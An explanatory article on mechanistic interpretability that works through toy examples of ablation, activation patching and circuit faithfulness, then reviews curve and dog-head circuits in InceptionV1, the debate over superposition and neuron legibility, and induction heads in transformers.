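# Finding circuits in trained neural networks before building a theory of them

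## What a circuit is, and the argument for finding circuits first

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the parts inside a trained neural network to explain how it arrives at its outputs. Much of their work is finding circuits, which are small groups of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as recognising a curve in an image or copying a name from earlier in a sentence. Some of the field's founders think this work should come first. They think researchers know too little about what networks contain to write a good general theory of them, and that such a theory should be developed from the circuits people find. Other researchers are already building theory from the mathematics of training.

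### How a network computes, and why it stays a black box

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. The network receives an image or a text as a list of numbers. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule, ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it. The last layer's numbers are the output, such as a score for each kind of object or for each word that might come next.

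A network's activations change with every input, but its weights stay the same once training has ended. Before training, engineers choose the layout of the network and give the weights random values. The training program then repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error as a single number, the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training usually changes only the strengths of the connections, not which neurons connect to which, as Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, pointed out in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the consequence in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

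The phrase "black box" is therefore a little misleading, because anyone who has a network's weights can look at all of it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues stress that the layout, the data, the objective and the rule for updating weights are all explicit, and that a researcher can record every weight and activation. They argue that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. Ordinary software behaves as it does because a programmer wrote it that way. Dario Amodei, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a large language model instead contains vast matrices of billions of numbers that nobody wrote. He borrows Olah's description of such systems as grown more than built.

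A weight can't be understood without knowing what it connects. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah compared neurons to the variables of a computer program and weights to its code, which nobody can follow without knowing what the variables hold. For this reason, researchers had often inspected the weights in the first layer of image models, which act directly on the red, green and blue values of the pixels, but almost never those in later layers. To understand the later weights, researchers have to work out what each neuron responds to. They can run many images through the network and collect those that activate the neuron most, or they can start from noise and adjust the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Olah prefers the second method, called feature visualisation, because it separates cause from correlation. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised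 the activation.

### Inside a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, and their parts need some introduction. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list is the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At the start it holds only an encoding of the token itself. Every layer then adds its own output to it. For layer *i*,

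stream after layer *i* = stream after layer *i* − 1 + attention output + MLP output.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and all the layers exchange information through it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

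The attention output in the formula comes from several attention heads working in parallel. A head copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. For the current token, it computes how much weight to give each earlier token, takes information from their streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that where a head copies from is mathematically separate from what it copies, so researchers can study each on its own. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a layer of neurons that processes each token's stream independently. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block.

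Because every component only adds to the stream, the output of one layer can affect a component many layers later, so circuits in transformers can skip layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the usual convention, in which the nodes of the graph are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge joins two of them whenever the output of one can contribute to the other. Some researchers use smaller nodes, down to single neurons.

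### The vocabulary on three neurons

An invented network, small enough to check by hand, shows what the field's main terms mean. Its input is the colour of a spot, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. It has three neurons:

- A = red + green − 1, or zero if that is negative
- B = blue
- C = red + green + blue

The output is a score for "yellow", equal to 4A − 4B + C. On four test spots the network gives these numbers:

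| Spot (red, green, blue) | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| White (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Blue (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Black (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A **feature** is a property of the input that the network represents. Neuron B by itself represents the presence of blue. No single neuron represents yellow, since neuron A is as active for white as for yellow, but the combination A − B equals 1 for yellow, 0 for white and black, and −1 for blue. This combination is a direction in the space of activations, and a direction can represent a feature just as a neuron can. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature's activation should change the model's behaviour in the way the feature's supposed meaning implies.

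A **circuit** is a subset of a network's nodes, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. A natural proposal here is the circuit made of A, B and the output, with the weights +4 and −4, leaving out C. The hypothesis is that the network detects yellow by adding evidence for red and green together and subtracting evidence for blue. The remaining terms describe ways to test this.

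**Ablation** removes a component's contribution to see what changes. In mean ablation, the researcher replaces the activation with its average over a set of inputs. On the yellow spot, mean-ablating C lowers the score from 6 to 5.5, while mean-ablating either A or B lowers it to 4. So A and B matter more, as the hypothesis implies. The choice of replacement value affects the result. Setting B to zero instead leaves the score on yellow unchanged, because B was already zero, and this makes B look irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

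**Activation patching** replaces an activation from one input with the activation from another. The first run uses the yellow spot and scores 6, and the second uses the white spot and scores 3. The third run uses yellow again but gives B the value it had for white, and the score drops to 2, so B carries information that distinguishes yellow from white. Patching A doesn't change the score, because A is 1 for both inputs. A still matters, since patching it with its value for blue instead of white also lowers the score to 2. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two chosen inputs.

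The procedure is the same in a language model. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris.

The direction of the copying matters too. Copying activations from a disrupted run into a normal one tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Copying from the normal run into the disrupted one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use small logical circuits to show that the two tests can disagree. If an output needs both of two components, disrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but disrupting one has no visible effect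 because the other still produces the output. Real transformers contain such backup components, so a researcher who tests in only one direction can miss part of a circuit.

**Faithfulness** measures how far a proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole network when the researcher ablates everything else. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the usual formula:

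faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full network's score − score with everything ablated).

On the yellow spot, the circuit of A and B scores 5.5 with C set to its average. With all three neurons set to their averages, the score is 1.5. The circuit's faithfulness is (5.5 − 1.5) ÷ (6 − 1.5), or about 0.89. A alone would reach only 0.44. Arora and colleagues also measure completeness, which ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. Ablating A and B gives a score of 2, so completeness is (2 − 1.5) ÷ 4.5, or about 0.11. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In real studies, researchers average over many inputs, and the score is often the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

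These percentages depend on how researchers measure them. The faithfulness of the same circuit on the same input falls from 0.89 to 0.67 when the replacement values are zeros instead of averages. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports similar sensitivity in a well-known language-model circuit, whose score changed with the replacement value and with whether the researchers ablated nodes or edges. Barez and colleagues add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour.

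### Three speculative claims

The case for starting with circuits goes back to March 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at the AI company OpenAI, published *Zoom In*. They proposed studying networks at the scale of single neurons and weights, while most interpretability work at the time aimed at simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. They compared this change of scale to the introduction of the microscope in biology. Seeing cells changed what biologists studied, they wrote, so cell biology was more than a careful kind of zoology.

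Olah and colleagues state their position as three claims, following the German biologist Theodor Schwann, who summarized an early cell theory in three claims in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but his third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues present this as a reason to state strong claims early, even ones that may turn out false, and they call their own claims speculative. They intend the claims both as descriptions of networks and as advice on how to study them.

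Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them. In 2020 some researchers took meaningful neurons for granted, while others suspected that the apparent examples were responding to textures or other local patterns. Olah and colleagues relied on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and their examples came from a single image model. They also reported that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This is a serious complication because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately. They explained polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons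 by spreading unrelated features over the same neurons. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

The researchers claim that weights connect features into circuits, subgraphs that people can also study and understand. This goes beyond cataloguing neurons. They report that once they knew what the neurons at both ends of a connection responded to, they could read an algorithm off the weights. They had expected a mess but found orderly structure, often with symmetries.

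Universality, the boldest of the three claims, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence was anecdotal, since they had seen only a few low-level features recur in several image models. They thought circuit research could survive without universality but would become a different kind of science. If the claim holds strongly, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that those stop changing every year. Universality matters far more to a general theory built from circuits than to the study of any one model.

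### Small claims that can be wrong

To argue that a young field should begin with such small objects, Olah and colleagues drew on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Kuhn distinguished "normal science", in which a community shares a paradigm, from periods when it has none and researchers struggle to make progress. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability was in a period of the second kind, because its researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge results. People from machine learning wanted benchmarks, while those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Both kinds of test measure whether a method is useful, which does not establish that its explanations are true.

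Their alternative was to treat a network as a biologist treats an organism, and to make claims about it that evidence could refute. This is feasible for a circuit but very hard for a whole network, because almost any general statement about something so complicated has exceptions. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do. In the three-neuron network, for example, if B subtracts the evidence for blue, then changing its weight from −4 to 0 should leave the yellow spot at 6 and raise the white spot from 3 to 7, so that the network ranks white above yellow. Any other result would refute this account of B. The prediction takes only arithmetic because the circuit is so small, and Olah and colleagues similarly say that statements about small circuits in general become questions of mathematical reasoning.

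A true statement about a dozen neurons covers very little of what a model does, so the argument needs one more step, which is its least secure. Olah and colleagues suggest that, with enough effort, people could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. Circuits could then serve as an "epistemic foundation" for interpretability, a level at which one can settle whether a claim is true. They word this as an impression and give no worked example. In the 80,000 Hours interview a year later, Olah guessed that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

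### Why not start from the top

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) argues for starting small, though he concedes that this is an odd choice if the questions that matter concern whole models. His reason is that a search from the top down too easily confirms what the researcher already believes. Suppose a researcher expects an image model to contain a dog-head detector and looks for it with a standard tool, the probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. The probe may predict dog heads very accurately from a layer that contains detectors only for snouts, fur and eyes, because those together almost always mean a dog. The researcher then reports a dog-head detector in a layer that has none, though the model may well build one in a later layer.

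The example is a good one because the hypothesis is reasonable and the probe works, yet the conclusion about how the model computes is still wrong. Examining the features in that layer and the weights that connect them to the next would expose the error. The example is a stronger argument against trusting probes alone than against theory in general, since a theorist who predicts numbers and then measures them is not making the same mistake.

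Olah also wants researchers to move beyond single circuits. Mathematicians rarely work from the axioms, and programmers rarely write assembly code, the elementary instructions that a processor executes, but both can return to the lower level, with effort, when they need to check a claim. He hopes research on neural networks can work the same way, and names several higher-level ideas that might build on circuits. Motifs are patterns that recur in many circuits, so understanding one helps researchers understand every circuit where it appears. Feature families are sets of features that differ only in some variable, which in image models may be orientation or hue. Some language models appear to have neurons for "token X in language Y". If most features belong to families, a model with millions of features might still be comprehensible, as a large database is when its entries follow a scheme.

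Olah's most ambitious suggestion is that one theory of circuits might explain both the course of training and scaling laws. A scaling law describes how loss falls as models grow, following a nearly straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Olah speculates that each circuit a model acquires lowers the loss by some amount, that larger models have room for more circuits, and that complex circuits cannot form until simpler ones exist. The theory would require knowing which circuits depend on which, how much capacity each takes up and how much each reduces the loss. He offers one piece of evidence, a type of attention-head circuit whose appearance leaves a visible bump in the loss curve of language models. He also says that superposition had so far hidden most such structure in language models, and that everything in the essay is highly uncertain.

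Olah accepts that a large-scale theory of networks could come before a small-scale one, just as biologists studied inherited traits before anyone knew that DNA carried them. Understanding the small scale then helps explain where the larger theory fails, as the physics of molecules explains why the ideal gas law breaks down when a gas condenses.

Simon and colleagues say a general theory should start from a first-principles description of training, make quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check, and cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", and compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. By these criteria, even a long list of well-understood circuits is not yet a theory.

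Whether circuit research is moving toward a theory depends on what it has produced, and we can ask three questions about each body of work. Did the researchers find a feature, a rough map of the components involved, or an algorithm they can state in full? How well did they check it, given that ablations, patching experiments and predictions about edited weights differ greatly in strength as tests? And what theory followed, meaning a principle that predicts what other networks will learn before anyone examines their internals?

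## Curve, dog and car detectors in an image model

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, learned to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories that include about a hundred kinds of dog. From 2018, Olah and colleagues tried to work out what its neurons respond to and how its weights produce those responses. The circuits they found are the first that anyone described in detail.

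The model is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron with the same weights at every position in the image. At each position, the neuron responds only to a small window. The connection between two neurons is therefore a grid of weights, for instance 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. Researchers name a neuron by its layer and number, so 3b:379 is neuron 379 in layer 3b, the fifth layer, which has 480 neurons.

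### Ten neurons for curves

Ten neurons in layer 3b respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, four based on their responses to images and three on their weights. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes the detailed experiments on the responses.

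Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers pushed it to generate varied images. The real photographs that activated a neuron most contained curves at the expected orientation, while those that activated it less contained curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Many of the strongest images for 3b:379 showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The researchers multiplied the previous layer's activations by the weights to calculate exactly what contributed to the neuron's activation, and found that it was the curves in the pictures.

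Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by how strongly 3b:379 had responded. But the neuron rarely responds strongly. It fires in 11 per cent of cases, usually very weakly, and most of the images that counted as curves produced a weak response or none. When the team weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and found faint curves in many pictures that Cammarata had marked as unrelated. The evidence that a strong response indicates a curve is therefore much better than the evidence that the neuron responds strongly whenever a curve is present.

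Drawn curves allow more control than photographs. Simple drawings with the right orientation and curvature raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference. Angles activated the neuron less, and its response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. But barely perceptible changes in a drawn curve could also move the activation by several standard deviations.

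When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's response faded as the next one's rose, which suggests that all ten detect the same shape at different angles. The ten leave two large gaps in the circle of angles, which the team explained partly by other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) fills in more of the gaps with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a layer's activations into a longer list of features. These additional curve detectors are not apparent from single neurons, so examining neurons one at a time misses some features even in the best-studied family.

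### From lines to curves

The remaining three arguments concern the circuit itself. Layer 3a already contains simpler curve detectors, and the ones in 3b get most of their input from these and from line detectors. When an early and a later detector have similar orientations, the grid of weights connecting them has strong positive values that trace a curve, with small negative or zero values around them. At each point along the curve, an early detector that finds a short piece of curve running in the right direction adds to the later neuron's activation. Early detectors for the opposite orientation subtract from it at every point.

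This subtraction would explain why detectors in 3a also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, but those in 3b do not.

Curve detectors in layer 3b that respond to different orientations have the same pattern of weights, but rotated. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, and one description therefore covers the whole family. The next layer also fits the account, because its neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors in the arrangement that each shape requires.

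The most demanding test was to rebuild the curve detector without copying the trained weights. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues wrote a short program that sets the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers according to their understanding of the algorithm. The resulting neurons respond to drawn curves much as the trained ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence than any collection of suggestive pictures, because a seriously mistaken account would be unlikely to produce a working detector.

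It shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but it can't show that the trained network does nothing else. Olah and colleagues say the natural neurons have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. The grids they read are also slightly simplified, because they multiply two successive steps together and leave out the ReLU between them.

The researchers expected to need a week for the curve family but spent months on it. They add that a family's basic function is usually clear at first glance, as it was for curves.

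### Blurred backgrounds and dog heads

The model also contains high-low frequency detectors, which are harder to guess in advance than curve detectors. These neurons respond when one side of their window contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. The researchers were puzzled at first, then concluded that these neurons help to find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. Like curve detectors, they come in families whose members differ only in orientation. Olah and colleagues say that all seven kinds of argument apply to them with small changes.

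The dog-head circuit spans four layers. Two mirrored pathways run through three of them, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Neurons at the end of the circuit take input from both pathways and respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

A made-up example shows what the inhibition does. Let *L* and *R* be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. One pathway outputs *L* − *R* and the other outputs *R* − *L*, with negative values replaced by zero. The final neuron adds the two outputs, giving 1 when only one kind of evidence is present and 0 when both are equally strong, which is the logical operation XOR. The real circuit only approximates this.

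The weights in this circuit depend on the position of each part, whereas a cruder network could recognise dogs by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. A neuron that detects a head with a neck responds to the head only when it is on the correct side of the neck. At the union step, the regions of positive weight extend in different directions for the two orientations, so that the snouts end up at the same point.

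To test the account, the researchers removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks. The network then misclassified animals that faced right, as expected if the account is right. The evidence is weaker than for curves, because nobody rebuilt this circuit by hand, and Olah and colleagues mention that parts of a head also influence the later neurons through more direct connections that bypass both pathways.

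### How far the detectors recur

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four models with considerably different layouts: InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. A few low-level features also appeared in models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. *Curve Detectors* reports curve detectors in every vision model the team had explored in detail.

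The researchers set a higher standard than this for universality. Two neurons in different models can have highly correlated activations without representing the same feature. For example, one might detect fur and the other dogs' bodies. To make a convincing comparison, researchers would first have to establish what the neurons detect in each model, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them over several layers. The 2020 evidence includes very little about circuits, and doesn't show whether another network would build its dog detector from two mirrored pathways.

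Animal brains would be a harder test, because they differ from artificial networks in far more than layout. Neuroscientists already believed that some biological neurons detect curves. Artificial curve detectors respond a little more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. *Curve Detectors* cites an experiment in which one of the most effective images for a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex was a circular shape with lines protruding from it. The paper calls this resemblance weak evidence.

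Olah and colleagues wrote that using a feature found in a network to successfully predict one later found in an animal would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

### Cats, cars and superposition

In the deeper layers, Olah and colleagues found neurons they could not describe as simply. The best known is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They considered whether these had something subtle in common, but rejected the idea because feature visualisation had produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which looked to them like separate targets.

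A second example seemed to show how such neurons arise. Layer 4c contains a neuron that detects cars, with positive weights for wheels at the bottom of its input window and for car windows at the top. Olah and colleagues expected another car neuron in the next layer, but this one fed into several neurons that appeared to be mainly dog detectors. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so it did not seem to be mixing cars with dogs because it couldn't tell them apart. The researchers concluded that the network was saving neurons, and they cited this circuit as evidence for superposition.

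An invented example with four neurons shows how this could work. Each neuron has an activation of 1 for a different breed of dog. A car has no neuron of its own but activates all four at 0.5. A later layer can detect the car by adding the four activations and subtracting 1. It can detect each breed by subtracting 0.5 from that breed's neuron and doubling the result. Negative results become zero, as in a ReLU.

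| Image | Four activations | Car reading | Breed readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of breed 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Dogs of breeds 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Car and dog of breed 1 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

Four neurons can store five features without error if only one is present at a time. Two dogs together produce a false reading of a car, and a car with a dog doubles the readings for both. So the arrangement is worthwhile only if the features rarely occur together.

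It also works better with more neurons. In the example, the direction for "car" is 60 degrees from the direction for each breed. If the network spread the car evenly over 100 neurons, each would need only a tenth of the full activation, and the angle would be about 84 degrees, close to a right angle. A car would then barely affect any one dog neuron. Small networks trained on artificial data learn such arrangements when each feature is rare.

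Superposition was the closest thing to a general principle that came out of the InceptionV1 work. If it holds, researchers can learn very little from the combination of features in any one neuron. Many therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders to recover the features first.

A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, however. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. In the simplest, two neurons store just two features. One feature activates both neurons positively, and the other activates them with opposite signs. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features' directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons.

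### The evidence reread in 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had found the car circuit with one other person, withdrew their interpretation of it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the famous examples of superposition in vision were errors and that a network's neurons are mostly legible as they are. Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

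Cammarata's objection to the car circuit is that no later neuron recovers the car from the supposed dog neurons. In the four-neuron example, superposition needs a similar recovery step, and without it the car isn't stored there in any useful sense. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other in print. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) adds that, in the new account, the neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera directly, whether dogs or cars. Feature visualisation had shown dogs because ImageNet contains so many of them.

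Neuron 4e:55 has a similar explanation. According to 高, Cammarata's team concluded that it detects V shapes after keeping the visualisation procedure closer to how real images activate the neuron and examining the images that push its activation furthest below zero. Foxes' faces, flames, car fronts and the spray from a fireboat activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

If this is right, feature visualisation misled the people who trusted it most. Everything in a visualisation raises the neuron's activation, as Olah had stressed, but some of it may be incidental to what the neuron distinguishes. The new description could also be wrong, because with enough effort one can find a common property in almost any set of images. The flames and the fireboat are some evidence for it, since they have nothing to do with cats or cars. Drawn V shapes and circles, like the drawn curves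 used on 3b:379, would be a cleaner test.

Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He later updated the network's architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He blames the original result on architectural problems that overloaded the later layers, and on weak tools that made those layers look harder to interpret than they were. He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has neurons for many kinds of car.

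That result bears on theory, because superposition implies that a small network will combine unrelated things, but Cammarata argues that it will use broader categories. In a more extreme test, which 高 describes, he cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One covered curves and rings at every orientation, replacing the earlier family of ten neurons.

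This prediction provides a real test, though 3b may not be the hardest place to try it. Superposition works best for features that seldom appear, and lines and curves are common in ordinary photographs. The range of model sizes is more informative because it includes the late layers, where features such as particular cars are rarer.

Cammarata calls the replacement principle recursive generalization. A neuron starts out responding to one thing and comes to respond to others during training, each related to the one before, so the first and last may seem to have nothing in common. In a language model, a neuron for the sound "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sound. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 design, tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find, and saw them spread into neighbouring categories in the same way. The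 idea explains these mixtures well after the fact, but it would be a stronger theory if it could predict which responses a neuron will add.

### Do language models look the same?

The essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which Cammarata's team treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. They estimate that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had judged about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

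The figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different models, tools and criteria. Cammarata himself warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and what one counts as a single thing.

Other researchers were divided. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article from that October, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of leading models' inner workings that anyone understands at below 0.01 per cent, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some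 readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right. Labeling what activates a neuron is much easier than explaining how the model uses it, as the months spent on ten curve detectors show.

Potts's complaint is weaker now than it was in October. In November, Cammarata and four Goodfire colleagues published measurements on a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions. From a description alone, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Using the descriptions to simulate neurons' strong activations undid 73 per cent of the restorable damage from ablating them. The simulation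 result is more impressive, because telling a matching passage from a random one is fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a language model's output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Judged by its inputs, this neuron seems as mixed as the cat and car neuron, but it has one simple effect on the output. Much of the dispute over how many neurons are polysemantic is about whether to judge them by their inputs or their outputs.

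Circuits made of legible neurons could still be large. Tigges and colleagues could ablate the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they studied on each pass with only a 2.9 per cent rise in loss, which suggests that few neurons matter at any moment. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear description, someone would still have to explain how they work together to predict the next token.

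## Induction heads in language models

The best-known circuit in language models consists of attention heads, with no neurons, and it continues repeated text. If token B followed token A earlier and A has just appeared again, the circuit raises the score for B. Researchers write this as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked out the circuit in 2021 in tiny transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers, and they called the head that does the copying an induction head. Its appearance during training causes, or at least coincides with, the bump in the loss curve that Olah mentions in *Interpretability Dreams*. Several groups have since built mathematical theories of how the circuit forms.

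### Two heads on a four-word text

An attention head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. Elhage and colleagues noticed that these always act in pairs, so each pair can be multiplied into a single matrix. The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines where the head copies from. The output-value matrix, W_OV, determines what it copies and how that affects the output. If *x_i* is the residual stream at position *i*, then, leaving out a scaling constant,

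score of position *j*, seen from position *i* = *x_i*ᵀ W_QK *x_j*

output at position *i* = sum over *j* of (attention to *j*) × W_OV *x_j*.

A softmax converts the scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights add up to 1.

In a one-layer model, the streams that a head compares hold little more than the tokens. Such a head can learn that "mind" is likely after "keep" and "in", but it can't find what followed the current word last time, because no position holds a record of the word before it. One-layer heads also make characteristic mistakes. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because it computes where to attend separately from what to predict.

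Two layers solve the problem. Take the text "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", with one token per word and invented scores:

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Score from the last "Mrs" | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | nothing | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | met | Dursley | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | Mrs | met | 0 | 0.007 |

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and adds a copy of that earlier token to the stream. The copy occupies different directions from the encoding of the position's own token, so later heads can read either one. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "Mrs", and compares it with what the previous-token head added at each position. Only position 2 matches, so with a score of 5 for a match and 0 otherwise, it receives *e*⁵ ÷ (*e*⁵ + 3), or 98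 per cent of the attention.

The output-value matrix then reads position 2's own token, "Dursley", and raises its logit. If full attention adds 4 to the logit, "Dursley" gains about 3.9, which makes it about 50 times more likely relative to a word that isn't in the text.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. A head's output can also enter a later head's queries (Q-composition) or the content that the later head copies (V-composition). In the two-layer model they analyzed, the only significant composition they found was K-composition, between one head in the first layer and several in the second.

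Elhage and colleagues tested the account in two ways. First, they gave the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The sequence had no grammar or familiar phrases, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. Second, they checked the weights. Both the matching and the copying steps should map tokens to themselves, and a matrix that does this tends to have positive eigenvalues, meaning that some combinations of tokens raise their own scores. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both steps. Elhage and colleagues caution that positive eigenvalues don't strictly prove copying. Still, they could state the whole algorithm and locate each step in the weights, which is more than researchers had achieved for the dog-head circuit.

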